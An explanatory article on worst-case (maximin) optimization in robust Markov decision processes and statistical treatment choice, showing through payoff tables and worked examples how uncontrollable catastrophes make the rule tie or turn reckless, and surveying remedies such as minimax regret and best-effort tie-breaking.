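# Worst-case optimization in artificial agents facing catastrophes they cannot influence

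## Worst-case optimization and the catastrophe no act can prevent

Worst-case optimization means choosing the action whose worst possible outcome is least bad. It is used when the chooser does not know which of several possible worlds is the real one. The statistician Abraham Wald built a general theory of decisions from data around this idea in the 1940s, and economists, control engineers and computer scientists later adapted it. Economists mostly call it maximin, because it maximizes a minimum. Designers of artificial agents (programs that choose one action after another to earn a numerical score) use it when they do not fully trust the model of the world on which an agent plans.

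Worst-case optimization has an old weakness when an agent cannot influence whether a disaster happens. If the possibilities it considers include such a disaster, that disaster is likely to be the worst case for every option. The agent then compares its options only by how they would fare if the disaster were certain.

### Policies, models and values

Researchers usually model an agent's problem as a Markov decision process, or MDP. *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, a set of lecture notes by Grand-Clément (2026), gives the standard form: a set of states the world can be in, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and a reward for every step. In a medical application, the states might be a patient's conditions and the actions the treatments. "Markov" refers to the simplifying assumption that these probabilities depend only on the current state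 and action, not on earlier history.

A policy is a rule for what the agent does in each situation. The simplest kind assigns one fixed action to each state. More elaborate policies randomize between actions or depend on everything that has happened so far.

Rewards that come later count for less. A discount factor, written γ and lying between 0 and 1, multiplies a reward once for every step of delay. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 that arrives in ten steps counts for about 0.35, and a reward of 1 at every step forever adds up to 10. The value of a policy π in a model M is the discounted total that the policy earns there on average:

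$$V(\pi, M) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t\right]$$

where r_t is the reward at step t. If the designers know M exactly, they look for the policy with the highest value, and standard algorithms find it.

They rarely know it exactly, and usually estimate it from the observed frequencies in a finite record of past transitions. An uncertainty set is the collection of models they still regard as possible. In Grand-Clément's example, the set contains every transition table whose entries all lie within a small distance ε of the observed frequencies, with a smaller ε where the data are plentiful. A robust MDP is an MDP whose transition probabilities lie somewhere in such a set.

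### The worst-case rule and its appeal

For an uncertainty set U, the worst-case rule picks the policy that solves

$$\max_{\pi} \; \min_{M \in U} \; V(\pi, M)$$

The formula first scores each policy by what it earns in the model in U where it earns least, then selects the policy with the highest score.

Many researchers picture this as a game in which the agent commits to a policy and an opponent then picks the model that is worst for it. They can use this picture without believing that the opponent exists. *Post-Hoc Robustness for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses it for agents that must cope with disturbances after training. In *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes*, Abate, Badings and colleagues (2025) give the example of a drone in uncertain wind. The wind does not depend on how the drone flies, so planning only for the worst wind may be too conservative.

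Engineers put up with the pessimism because trusting the estimated model can fail badly. *First-order Policy Optimization for Robust Markov Decision Process* (Li, Lan and Zhao, 2022) gives a small example. At the start, an agent can go right and collect 1 at once, or go left along a chain of states to a prize worth 1.01 after discounting. The walk is safe in the estimated model, so the best plan there is to go left. But if each step really carries a 1% chance of dropping into a dead end, the value of going left falls to about 0.37 over 100 steps and about 0.05 over 300. With 100 steps, tossing a coin between left and right would do better than the "optimal" plan. *Online Policy Optimization for Robust MDP* (2022) shows more generally that in some robust MDPs, the best policy for the estimated model does worse, in the worst case, than acting at random.

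If the uncertainty set contains both of Li and colleagues' models, an agent following the worst-case rule goes right. It loses 0.01 by doing so if the estimate was correct and avoids a loss of 0.63 (on the 100-step chain) if the estimate was slightly off, so going right is worthwhile on almost any view of the odds.

The worst-case rule does not always discourage learning either. In one of Grand-Clément's examples, an agent keeps returning to a fork where one action leads to a good state, with a reward of 1, and the other to a bad state, with no reward. The two possible models differ in which action is the good one. Without memory, the agent can do no better than toss a coin at every visit. With memory, it can toss the coin once, see which state it reaches, and take the good action from then on. At a discount factor of 0.9, this raises the guaranteed value from about 2.37 to about 4.29, so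 the rule favours the policy that learns.

It is hard to know how much pessimism to build into an agent. *Optimizing Norm-Bounded Weighted Ambiguity Sets for Robust MDPs* (2019) identifies the field's main challenge as finding solutions that are robust without being overly conservative. Usually, "overly conservative" means that the agent gives up somewhat more reward than it needed to. A catastrophe outside the agent's control causes a different kind of problem.

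### The payoff table

Suppose an agent makes a single decision. It can carry on as before (Steady), put its effort into something of lasting worth (Build), or use up its resources now (Party). There are two scenarios. In Ordinary, the world goes on. In Doomed, the world ends soon after the decision, for reasons unrelated to the agent. The table gives two versions of Doomed.

| Act | Ordinary | Doomed, version 1 | Doomed, version 2 |
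|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Build | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Party | 3 | 0 | 1 |

Each scenario is a very small model, each act is a policy, and the payoffs are the values. Discounting has no effect because there is only one decision.

In version 1, Steady, Build and Party all have a lowest payoff of 0, so the rule ranks them equally. The program still has to return something, so it either picks an act arbitrarily, such as the first in the list, or continues what the agent was already doing. This is paralysis, because neither effort nor evidence can make a difference.

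The worst-case rule rates Steady and Party as highly as Build. This tie is hard to defend, because Build is at least as good as the other two acts in both scenarios and better in Ordinary. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined*, calls acts like Steady and Party "weakly dominated" and reports a consensus among decision theorists that choices should respect dominance.

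Maskin (1979), in *Decision-Making Under Ignorance with Implications for Social Choice*, formulated a condition that the worst-case rule violates. Adding scenarios in which all acts have the same outcome should not change which acts are best. If Ordinary is the only scenario, the worst-case rule picks Build. Adding version 1 of Doomed, where the acts do not differ, removes the preference for Build. Maskin proved that if a rule satisfies this condition along with several others (among them that it respects dominance, that the labels of the scenarios do not matter, and that its choices do not jump in the limit as payoffs gradually change), it must treat all scenarios as equally likely and maximize the average payoff, which is no longer worst-case reasoning.

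In version 2, the lowest payoffs are 0 for Steady, 0 for Build and 1 for Party, so the rule picks Party. It would not pick a random mix of acts, since any chance of Steady or Build lowers the payoff in Doomed. The agent gives up 7 points in Ordinary, the difference between Build and Party, to gain 1 point in Doomed. This is recklessness, because the rule picks the act that is best if disaster is certain, even though that act does much worse if it is not. Maskin's condition does not apply to this version, because the acts differ in Doomed, if only by one point. Dominance does not rule out Party either, since Party is now the best act in Doomed.

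Both failures come from the same piece of arithmetic. Let D be a scenario in which every policy does at least as badly as it does anywhere else, so that V(π, D) ≤ V(π, M) for every policy π and every model M in U. Then the minimum over models is always V(π, D), and the rule shrinks to

$$\max_{\pi} \; V(\pi, D)$$

The choice now depends only on the policies' values in D. If all the policies have the same value there, they tie. Otherwise, the rule selects the one with the highest value, even if it leads by only a thousandth of a point. In version 2, the rule would still select Party even if Build's payoff in Ordinary were ten million. The severity of the disaster doesn't matter either, since subtracting 1,000 from every payoff in Doomed would leave both verdicts unchanged.

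The formula also doesn't include the probability of D, so the worst-case rule gives the same answer whether that probability is one in a million or 99%. Suppose instead that the agent maximizes its average payoff and that Doomed has probability q. In version 1, Build is best at every q below 1. In version 2, Build averages 10(1 − q) and Party averages 3(1 − q) + q, so Party is better only when q is greater than 7/8. When q is one in a million, Build averages almost exactly 10 and Party almost exactly 3.

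Probability still matters earlier, when someone decides which scenarios belong in the uncertainty set. Manski stresses that the scenarios should be credible, given plausible theory and the available data, and Grand-Clément suggests using confidence intervals around the estimated probabilities. A designer could therefore exclude Doomed as too far-fetched, and the rule would again recommend Build. But a scenario that barely qualifies for the set can determine the agent's choice by itself, and excluding it removes its influence entirely. Neither treatment looks right for a disaster that is improbable but still a real possibility.

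### Bostrom's argument

The philosopher Nick Bostrom turned this weakness into a general argument against maximin in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), a paper about risks of human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's potential. He starts from the premise that nobody can reduce such risk to zero. For example, a vacuum collapse that began long ago in a remote galaxy might reach the Earth at any moment, and no human action could stop it. Extinction in the near future is therefore the worst possible result of everything we might do. Under maximin, we should therefore choose whatever brings the greatest benefit on the assumption that extinction is imminent. Bostrom says this implies that we should all start partying as if there were no tomorrow, which he considers implausible.

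Version 2 of the table is a simple example of this argument. It depends on the extra point for Party, which assumes that some ways of spending the last days are better than others. Without that point, the result is version 1, in which maximin ranks every act equally and partying is only as good as anything else. A defender of maximin would probably reply that a vacuum collapse is too unlikely to belong on the list. That may be sensible, but it is a judgement of probability, and people use maximin largely because they do not trust themselves to make such judgements.

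Bostrom proposes a rule of thumb called maxipok, which is to maximize the probability of an "OK outcome", one that avoids existential catastrophe. Unlike worst-case optimization, maxipok takes probabilities into account, and it directs effort to the risks that people can reduce. In the payoff table, no act changes the chance of Doomed, so all three are equally good by maxipok and other considerations have to decide between them. Bostrom can accept that, since he does not offer maxipok as a complete theory of choice. In *Against Maxipok*, MacAskill and Assadi (2026) dispute the rule on other grounds, arguing that it depends on the assumption that possible futures fall into two sharply separated clusters.

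### How much the agent can do about it

A good deal depends on whether the agent can avert the catastrophe, can only soften it, or cannot touch it at all.

The best-known objection to maximin concerns a catastrophe that the agent can avert. In *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?*, a critique of John Rawls, Harsanyi (1975) imagines a New Yorker choosing between a dull, badly paid job in New York and an excellent job in Chicago that requires a flight. The worst outcome of going is death in a plane crash, which is worse than having the poor job, so maximin requires staying, however small the chance of a crash and however much better the Chicago job. Harsanyi adds that a person who took the principle seriously could never cross a street.

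This is a strong objection to how much maximin gives up for safety. Still, the rule does provide the safety its users want, because staying in New York removes the risk of dying in that crash. Harsanyi grants that maximin is sometimes reasonable, when the policy it picks also does well on average, or nearly as well as any other. Going right in Li and colleagues' example meets this condition unless the estimated model is almost certainly correct, and even then the loss is only 0.01.

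Harsanyi's example assumes, in parentheses, that the New Yorker has no chance of dying soon from any other cause. Realistically, that chance is above zero, so death is the worst outcome of both job offers. If the two deaths are equally bad, the jobs tie, and worst-case optimization yields no advice instead of absurdly cautious advice.

When the agent can soften a catastrophe but not prevent it, the merits of the rule depend on how much the agent gives up in Ordinary and how much it gains in Doomed. If Steady included laying in supplies and scored 4 in Doomed, the rule would pick Steady, giving up 4 points in Ordinary to gain 4 in Doomed. An agent that maximized its average score would agree if it thought Doomed more likely than not, and many people would accept that trade as insurance even if they thought Doomed much less likely. The rule becomes reckless when the agent can do almost nothing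 to soften the catastrophe. In version 2, it gives up 7 points to gain 1. If Party scored only 0.01 in Doomed, the rule would still choose it, although Party would have the higher average score only if the chance of Doomed were above 99.8%.

In Version 1, no act can prevent the catastrophe, and the rule fails even at the fork, where it previously worked well. If we add a model to Grand-Clément's example in which both actions always lead to the bad state, every policy has a worst-case value of 0. By this measure, an agent that learns from its first step does no better than one that tosses a coin forever or takes the wrong action every time, even though learning is as useful as before in the two original models, where actions affect the outcome. In the early 1950s, the statistician Leonard Savage made a similar complaint about decision rules that can leave all the evidence unused.

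In everyday speech, a catastrophe is a very bad event. The worst-case rule uses the same notion, because it considers only how low the value goes. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) instead compares the agent's performance with a baseline, the value people would have attained if nobody had deployed the agent. Performance is harmful only if it falls below this baseline, and catastrophic only if it falls far below it, so knocking over a vase is not catastrophic. A disaster that happens with or without the agent lowers the baseline and the agent's result equally, so it does not count against the agent. The worst-case rule has no such baseline, so it does not separate losses the agent causes from those that would have happened anyway.

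Researchers have proposed several repairs: breaking ties in favour of policies that no other policy dominates, minimizing regret, restricting the list to environments where success is possible, comparing each policy with a baseline, and weighting scenarios by a prior probability. A policy's regret in a scenario is the gap between what it earns there and the most any policy could earn there. Minimax regret chooses the policy whose largest regret over all scenarios is smallest. Manski notes that people sometimes confuse it with maximin.

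## Statistical decision rules that ignore all evidence

Savage's complaint concerned Wald's original subject, how to act on data. A doctor running a drug trial, for instance, needs a decision rule that fixes in advance what to do for each possible result. Such a rule is a policy, and the possible states of the world form the uncertainty set. Manski (2019) explains in *Econometrics for Decision Making* that Wald scored a decision rule in each state by its average result over repeated samples. The worst-case rule then compares these scores.

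Wald cared a good deal about whether evidence was worth its cost. In *From Wald to Savage*, Giocoli (2011) traces the worst-case rule in statistics to a 1939 paper by Wald, who called it reasonable for a statistician who does not want to rely on prior probabilities. In 1943, a US Navy captain complained that tests of naval shells went on long after an experienced officer could see which firing method was better. Wald responded with a procedure that stops a test as soon as the results are clear enough.

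Savage noticed in 1951 that the worst-case rule can make experiments pointless. He called the rule "ultra-pessimistic" and objected that in some cases, under this rule, "no amount of relevant experimentation should deter the actor" from behaving as if completely ignorant (quoted in Manski's lecture slides, *Statistical Decision Theory for Treatment Choice*). In *Statistical Treatment Rules for Heterogeneous Populations*, Manski (2004) applied Wald's theory to the choice between medical treatments and found that the worst-case rule ignores the trial data there.

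### A trial of a new treatment

Suppose that an old treatment cures a fraction α of patients and a new one cures a fraction β. A planner runs a trial and then chooses a treatment for everyone else. Let E[d] be the average probability, over repeated trials, that decision rule d adopts the new treatment. The rule's score, meaning the fraction of later patients it cures on average, is

$$\alpha + (\beta - \alpha)\, E[d]$$

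If the planner knows nothing about either treatment, α and β can each lie anywhere from 0 to 1. In the worst state, neither treatment cures anybody, so every decision rule scores 0. Guggenberger, Mehta and Pavlov (2023) point out in *Minimax regret treatment rules with finite samples* that all the rules therefore tie. Choosing the treatment that cured more trial patients is no better by worst-case score than choosing the one that cured fewer. This is version 1 of the payoff table in a medical setting, because nothing the planner does can help if both treatments are useless.

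The planner ranks the decision rules before the trial, over all the states, so the ranking includes the state in which no treatment works, even though a single cure would rule it out. Waiting for the data would not help much. Sixty cures among 100 patients are logically compatible with a cure rate of one in a million, so states almost as bad as the worst one remain possible. Manski makes the general point that a finite sample can be informative without shrinking the set of possible states. The planner could use the evidence only by excluding states that the data make very unlikely, as a designer does with confidence intervals.

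Now suppose we know from long experience that the old treatment cures 40% of patients, so only β is unknown. Never adopting the new treatment scores 0.4 in every state. Any rule that sometimes adopts it scores less than 0.4 in some state where the new treatment is worse, because a bad treatment occasionally does well in a trial. "Never adopt" therefore has the best worst case, whatever the trial results. The table compares it with a rule that adopts the new treatment if at least 5 of 10 trial patients recover.

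| Cure rate of the new treatment | Score of "never adopt" | Score of "adopt after 5 or more cures in 10" |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.400 | 0.393 |
| 31% | 0.400 | 0.385 |
| 60% | 0.400 | 0.567 |
| 80% | 0.400 | 0.797 |

The second rule does worst when the new treatment cures about 31% of patients, where it loses 1.5 cures per 100 patients. In the best state, where the new treatment always works, it gains 60. A larger trial reduces the loss but never removes it. With a million trial patients, adopting the new treatment whenever it cures more than 40% of them would lose less than one cure per 10,000 patients in the worst state, but the worst-case rule would still forbid it.

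This planner can avoid the worst outcome, as Harsanyi's New Yorker can avoid a plane crash by staying at home, but a planner with two useless treatments cannot. The worst-case rule can also ignore evidence when the agent cannot avert the disaster. Suppose the agent in the payoff table receives a forecast of the scenario before it acts, and the forecast is right 90% of the time in both scenarios. In version 2, choosing Build when the forecast is Ordinary and Party when it is Doomed earns 9.3 on average in Ordinary and 0.9 in Doomed, whereas always choosing Party earns 3 and 1. Since 0.9 is less than 1, the worst-case rule picks Party whatever the forecast. Even a forecast that was right 99.9% of the time would not change the choice.

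### When ignoring the data is optimal

*Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification* (Montiel Olea, Qiu and Stoye, 2025) gives a general condition under which a rule that uses no data is optimal by the worst-case standard. Its main example is a government considering a new policy, with estimates of the policy's effect in other countries. Even perfect knowledge of those countries might not settle whether the policy would work at home.

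Write W₀(θ) for welfare under the old policy in state θ, W₁(θ) for welfare under the new one, and U(θ) = W₁(θ) − W₀(θ) for the advantage of the new policy. The theorem assumes that U(θ) ≤ 0 in at least one state and that

$$\inf_{\theta} W_0(\theta) \;=\; \inf_{\theta:\, U(\theta) \le 0} W_0(\theta)$$

Here "inf" means the lowest value, or the limit the values approach if there is no lowest one. The condition holds when the old policy's worst case among states where it does at least as well as the new policy is as bad as its worst case across all states. Keeping the old policy regardless of the data then has the best possible worst case.

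To prove this, let d be any decision rule. Its score in state θ is W₀(θ) + U(θ)E[d]. In the states where U(θ) ≤ 0, the second term is zero or negative, so the score is at most W₀(θ). The worst score of d over all states is no higher than its worst score over these states, and so no higher than the right-hand side of the condition. The left-hand side is the score the old policy guarantees. Since the two sides are equal, no decision rule can guarantee more than the old policy.

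Both medical examples meet the condition. When the old treatment is known to cure 40%, W₀ is the same in every state, so the two sides are equal. When both treatments are unknown, W₀ has its lowest value, 0, in the state where both are useless and U is 0. The theorem allows ties, and in this second case all the other decision rules are optimal too.

The worst-case rule can use evidence from a trial if each treatment has its own bad state, in which the other treatment is better. Suppose the disease has two possible strains. The old treatment cures 60% of patients with one strain and 20% with the other, while the new treatment cures 30% and 50%. Without a trial, the planner can guarantee a cure rate of at most 40%, by assigning treatments at random in the right proportions. A trial that identifies the better treatment 90% of the time raises the guarantee to at least 47%, so the worst-case rule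 favours using it, as it favoured learning at Grand-Clément's fork. If there were a third possible strain, for which both treatments cure only 10%, the guarantee would be 10% with or without the trial. The trial would then be useless to the planner, just as adding the hopeless model made learning useless at the fork.

A natural response is to discard dominated rules first and apply the worst-case rule to the rest. This removes many bad rules in an ordinary trial of a new treatment. Manski cites a classical theorem showing that only threshold rules remain. These rules adopt the new treatment if the number of cures exceeds some cutoff, and may divide patients between the treatments if the number equals the cutoff. "Never adopt" is among the remaining rules because it is the best rule if the new treatment is worse.

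Montiel Olea and colleagues study a policy problem in which they assume normally distributed data and a range of possible data patterns, each compatible with both a helpful and a harmful policy. Changing a decision rule to make adoption more likely under one of these patterns improves the result if the policy helps and worsens it if the policy harms. They use this conflict to prove that no decision rule dominates another, so dominance can't break ties between rules.

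### Minimizing regret instead

Savage proposed minimax regret as the alternative. For a choice between two treatments, Manski (2026), in *Systemic Methodological Dysfunction in Statistical Research for Clinical Decisions*, explains that a decision rule's regret in each state is the probability that it picks the worse treatment multiplied by how much worse that treatment is. In a state where both treatments are useless, every rule has zero regret, so that state no longer affects the choice of rule.

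In the example with a 40% cure rate for the old treatment, "never adopt" has a largest regret of 0.6, which occurs if the new treatment always works. The rule that requires 5 cures in 10 has a largest regret of about 0.04. Dividing later patients equally between the two treatments after exactly 4 cures reduces it to about 0.03. The forecast in version 2 of the payoff table also becomes useful, because following it has a largest regret of 0.7, compared with 1 for always choosing Build and 7 for always choosing Party.

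The states that matter most for regret are usually ones where the data can mislead. Guggenberger and colleagues describe the trade-off facing an imaginary opponent who wants to cause as much regret as possible. A wide gap between the treatments increases the regret from a wrong choice, but it also makes the better treatment easier to recognize in a trial.

In many common settings, minimax regret comes close to what economists call the empirical success rule, which is to choose the treatment with the better average outcome in the trial. But in *Minimax regret treatment choice with finite samples*, Stoye (2009) found that the two rules can differ considerably, in both form and largest regret, when samples are small or the trial has certain designs.

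The empirical success rule also departs from medical convention, which puts the burden of proof on the new treatment. Manski gives the example of an early trial of the drug pair lopinavir–ritonavir for severe COVID-19. Of the 99 patients assigned to the drugs, 19 died within 28 days, compared with 25 of the 100 who received only standard care. The researchers concluded that the drugs had no observed benefit, because the difference was not statistically significant. Applied to deaths alone, the empirical success rule would have chosen the drugs. The reported confidence interval extended to 5.7 percentage points more deaths with the drugs, so a planner who wanted the best worst case relative to standard care within that interval would have refused them.

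Larger trials later found that the drugs did not reduce deaths, so anyone using the empirical success rule would have adopted them because of a chance result. But Manski's argument does not depend on the drugs having worked. If a new treatment is about as good as the old one, adopting it by mistake does little harm apart from side effects. Regret reflects how small that harm is, while the result of a significance test depends only on whether the evidence passes a threshold.

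Planners can also use regret to decide how much evidence to collect. Manski and the economist Aleksey Tetenov reconsidered a melanoma trial with 1,939 patients, which compared removing lymph nodes with keeping them under observation. The trial's designers had accepted a 17% chance of missing a survival difference of 5 percentage points, which amounts to an average loss of 0.0085. Manski and Tetenov calculated that 488 patients would have kept the loss within that limit in every possible state of the world, even after allowing for side effects. By contrast, a planner who follows the worst-case rule and knows how well the old treatment works has no reason to enroll any patients.

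### Can regret be ultra-pessimistic too?

Savage thought minimax regret was immune to the charge of ultra-pessimism. Parmigiani (1992), in *Minimax, Information and Ultrapessimism*, disagreed and gave an example in which regret is ultra-pessimistic and ordinary worst-case optimization is not. Parmigiani also studied decisions between two final acts in which the agent can gather data first. For any table of payoffs or regrets with at least three states, some experiment makes the minimax choice ultra-pessimistic.

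Someone who minimizes regret can rationally ignore useful information. Suppose, for example, that a patient has one of three infections, X, Y or Z. Drug A is worth 10 points more than drug B against X, while B is worth 10 points more against Y and 2 points more against Z. A test detects Z but can't tell X from Y. Without the test, tossing a coin between the drugs limits the largest regret to 5, and no other policy does better. With the test, the regret against Z falls to 0, but the largest regret is still 5 because the doctor still can't tell X from Y. A doctor who cares only about the largest regret would therefore pay nothing for the test, even though it sometimes reveals which drug is better.

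Sadler (2015), in *Minimax and the value of information*, accepts that such experiments exist but thinks they do limited damage to the case for minimizing regret. In some problems, no experiment has any value to an agent that follows the worst-case rule, whereas one can always devise an experiment worth paying for if the agent minimizes regret. In the example, a test for X would be worth paying for because it would remove all the regret. Sadler adds that agents who maximize their average payoff under a prior also decline to pay for some relevant experiments. A doctor who was certain that the infection was Y or Z would not pay for the Z test either, because drug B is better against both.

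This defence seems right, because ignoring a test that cannot change the largest regret is a much narrower fault than ignoring every possible test. But minimax regret can also lead to a rule that uses no data at all. Among the arguments against minimax regret, Manski lists a result by Stoye about patients who differ in a continuous characteristic, such as exact weight. If the planner assumes no connection between outcomes at different weights, the minimax-regret rule ignores the trial. No trial patient has exactly the same weight as the next patient to be treated, so under the planner's assumptions the trial provides no information about that patient. The trial data would become useful if the planner made the modest assumption that similar patients respond similarly.

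Minimax regret may also fail to single out one rule. Montiel Olea and colleagues show that infinitely many decision rules can minimize the maximum regret when the data leave enough doubt about whether a policy helps. The rules they construct do respond to the data, but the probability of adopting the policy after the same result can differ considerably from rule to rule. Montiel Olea and colleagues suggest choosing the rule that randomizes over the narrowest range of results.

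A more serious difficulty arises if the planner wants to maximize a quantile of the outcomes, such as the median, instead of the average. Guggenberger and colleagues consider outcomes between 0 and 1 and trials that include both treated and untreated patients. For every quantile except the very top one, every decision rule has a largest regret of 1, the maximum possible. All rules are therefore equally good by minimax regret, including those that ignore the data. If the planner already knows the relevant quantile for the old treatment and tests only the new one, never adopting the new treatment is optimal by minimax regret when that quantile is above 1/2, and always adopting it is optimal when the quantile is below 1/2. When it is exactly 1/2, all rules tie again.

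These results arise because a small change in probabilities can flip the median outcome. Suppose the old treatment fails 49% of patients and the new one fails everyone. The median outcome under the old treatment is a cure. If a decision rule has just a 3% chance of picking the new treatment, the overall failure rate rises to about 50.5% and the median outcome becomes a failure, which gives a regret of 1. A smaller chance of error has the same effect if the old treatment's failure rate is closer to 50%. Guggenberger and colleagues show that every rule incurs the full loss in some state. For a planner who cares about the average, a 3% chance of picking the wrong treatment increases the expected loss by only 3% of the difference between the two treatments.

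## Robust planning problems in which every policy is optimal

Unlike the planners in the medical examples, who choose a treatment once, an agent in a Markov decision process chooses at every step, and its earlier actions affect the rewards it can get later. Under the right assumptions, fast algorithms can still find a policy with the best worst case. But several policies, and sometimes all of them, can tie for the best worst case, and these algorithms then simply return one of them.

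### Finding the best worst case, state by state

Robust MDPs are very hard to solve without further assumptions. Grand-Clément proves that even computing the worst case of one fixed policy can be as hard as the Hamiltonian cycle problem, which asks whether a network has a round trip that visits every point exactly once. In the proof, only one point carries a reward, and the imaginary opponent picks transitions that keep the agent away from it for as long as the rules allow. The longest possible delay is a round trip through all the other points. A fast method for computing the worst case would therefore also determine quickly whether such a trip exists, and no known algorithm does that for every large network.

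Most researchers avoid the difficulty by assuming rectangularity, which means that the uncertainty about one state is independent of the uncertainty about the others. Suppose a drone has to cross two valleys. The uncertainty set is rectangular if the wind in each valley is a separate unknown, but not if a single weather system drives both winds, so that a headwind in one valley means a tailwind in the other. A designer who assumes rectangularity in the second case adds a model with headwinds in both valleys, which cannot happen. In their review of the field, *Sequential Decision-Making under Uncertainty*, Ou and Bi (2024) note that rectangular sets make the problem tractable but have a reputation for conservatism.

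Under rectangularity, the opponent's choice splits into a separate small problem for each state, and an algorithm called robust value iteration can solve the whole. It starts with a guess for the value of every state, such as 0, and improves the guesses in rounds. In each round, it goes through the states and considers every way of choosing an action there. For each one, it finds the possible transition probabilities that give the lowest total of immediate reward and discounted future value. The highest of these lowest totals becomes the state's new value:

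$$V_{n+1}(s) = \max_{\pi(s)} \; \min_{P \in U_s} \; \sum_a \pi(s,a)\left[R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V_n(s')\right]$$

Here U_s is the set of possible transition probabilities in state s, and π(s,a) is the probability that the policy takes action a there. Each round multiplies the largest error by at most γ, so at γ = 0.9 about 22 rounds reduce it to a tenth. The best policy may have to randomize, because the opponent knows the policy but not which action the agent will draw from it.

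### A model with no route to the reward

Abate and colleagues give an example with two states in which all policies are equally good under the worst-case rule. The agent starts in a state that gives no reward. Action a₁ takes it to the second state with probability ξ, and action a₂ with probability 2ξ. Otherwise the agent stays where it is. The second state gives a reward of 1 per step, and after each step there the agent has an equal chance of staying or returning to the first. The designers know only that ξ lies between 0 and 0.5.

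Let p be the chance of leaving the first state at each step, which is ξ under a₁ and 2ξ under a₂. With a discount factor of 0.9, the values of the two states satisfy

$$V_1 = 0.9\,[\,pV_2 + (1-p)V_1\,], \qquad V_2 = 1 + 0.9\,[\,0.5V_1 + 0.5V_2\,]$$

and solving for the starting state gives

$$V_1 = \frac{180\,p}{11 + 18\,p}$$

| ξ | Always a₁ | Always a₂ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 0.16 | 0.32 |
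| 0.1 | 1.4 | 2.5 |
| 0.5 | 4.5 | 6.2 |

Action a₂ is better in every model except the one with ξ = 0, where the agent can never reach the second state. That model is the worst case for all policies, so every policy has a worst-case value of 0. Robust value iteration gives the same result. The value of the second state rises from 1 to 1.45 and eventually to about 1.82, but the value of the first state stays at 0 in every round because the least favourable ξ is always 0. This problem extends version 1 of the payoff table to more than one step.

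The set can easily include a hopeless model. Suppose the agent has tried a₁ 100 times and reached the second state twice, so ξ cannot be 0. If the designers use a simple set that allows every probability within 0.05 of its observed frequency, the set still includes ξ = 0, because the observed frequency is only 0.02.

### Policies that no other policy dominates

One policy strictly dominates another if it earns at least as much in every model in the uncertainty set and more in at least one. Abate and colleagues call a policy best-effort if no other policy strictly dominates it. In the two-state example, only "always a₂" is best-effort, because any policy that sometimes takes a₁ earns less than "always a₂" when ξ is above 0 and no more when ξ is 0.

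Abate and colleagues propose choosing a policy that has the best worst case and is also best-effort, and they prove that one always exists when the uncertainty set is rectangular. Grand-Clément gives a short proof for a finite list of models by choosing, from the policies that tie for the best worst case, one with the highest total value across the models. If another policy dominated it, that policy would have at least as good a worst case, so it would also be one of the tied policies, and its total would be higher, which contradicts the choice.

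By itself, worst-case optimization ensures only that no other policy is better in every model. One of Grand-Clément's examples has two models, and the most any policy can guarantee is 1. The worst-case rule gives the same rank to policies that earn 1 in both models and to one that earns 1 in the first and 2 in the second.

*Pareto Adaptive Robust Optimality via a Fourier-Motzkin Elimination Lens* (Bertsimas, ten Eikelder and colleagues, 2020) states that robust optimization problems usually have several worst-case optimal solutions, which can perform quite differently in other scenarios. Its example is a simplified radiotherapy plan. Two parts of a tumour each need a dose between 50 and 60, and the doctor learns the exact amounts only halfway through the treatment. Each of the two sessions must deliver between 20 and 40. The aim is to give as little radiation as possible, because healthy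 tissue absorbs part of it.

In the worst case, the tumour needs a total dose of 60, whatever the doctor does. Every first dose from 20 to 40 therefore has the same worst case. But if the tumour needs only 50, a doctor who started with 25 can stop at 50, while one who started with 35 must deliver at least 55. A first dose of 30 or less is never worse than a higher one and is sometimes better.

An older tie-breaking method misses this because it compares only plans that fix both doses in advance. The fixed plans with the best worst case all deliver 60 whatever the tumour needs, so none of them dominates another. The advantage of a low first dose appears only if the comparison includes plans that use the later measurement.

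Agents that could learn face the same problem. Suppose that at Grand-Clément's fork, the first action leads to the good state with some unknown probability p between 0 and 1, and the second with probability 1 − p. At p = 1/2, both actions are equally good, and every policy is worth about 2.37. An agent that chooses by coin toss forever gets this value at every p. An agent that tosses once and then acts on what it saw has the same worst case, at p = 1/2, but dominates the first agent because it gets more at every other p, up to 4.29 when p is 0 or 1.

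However, Abate and colleagues consider only policies without memory. Among those, only tossing a coin forever has the best worst case, so their method would return it. Breaking ties can restore the value of evidence only if the candidates include policies that use evidence.

### Breaking the tie

The algorithm of Abate and colleagues narrows down the candidates in up to four steps and stops as soon as one policy is left:

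1. Run robust value iteration and keep the policies with the best worst case.
2. Of these, keep the policies with the highest value in their most favourable model.
3. Move slightly from the worst model towards the most favourable one, and keep the policies whose value rises fastest.
4. Move slightly back from the most favourable model, and keep the policies whose value falls most slowly.

In the two-state example, the second step selects a₂, which is worth 6.2 at ξ = 0.5, compared with 4.5 for a₁. The third step alone would also have selected a₂, because near ξ = 0 the value rises by about 33 per unit of ξ under a₂ and about 16 under a₁.

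If several policies survive all four steps, any of them can be chosen. The proof uses the fact that when the transition probabilities vary in only one state, a policy's value is one linear expression divided by another, as in the formula for V₁ above. Two such functions with the same value and slope at both ends of a line are equal everywhere on it. Abate and colleagues show that if a rival policy does better at some model on one side of the line, it does worse at a model on the other side, so the rival cannot dominate. This argument requires the line to pass through the interior of the uncertainty set. If the line runs along the edge, they replace the most favourable model with a nearby one.

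They tested the method on grids where an agent tries to reach a target in as few steps as possible. Sometimes the agent slips and stays where it is, and hitting an obstacle sends it back to the start. It has two actions for each direction, one with a fixed chance of slipping and one with an unknown chance that is no higher. The two are equally good in the worst case, but only a policy that always takes the second is best-effort. If the first action slipped 25% of the time and the second 15%, the agent would need about 1.33 attempts per square with the first and 1.18 with the second.

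When several actions were equally good in the worst case, PRISM, a widely used program for analysing MDPs, tended to keep the first one it found. The table shows the percentage of states in which its policy took the better action, depending on how often the model file listed that action first.

| Number of states | Never listed first | Listed first about half the time | Always listed first |
|---|---|---|---|
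| 100 | 21.9% | 59.6% | 89.9% |
| 900 | 23.3% | 62.0% | 87.4% |
| 10,000 | 21.2% | 39.3% | 85.4% |

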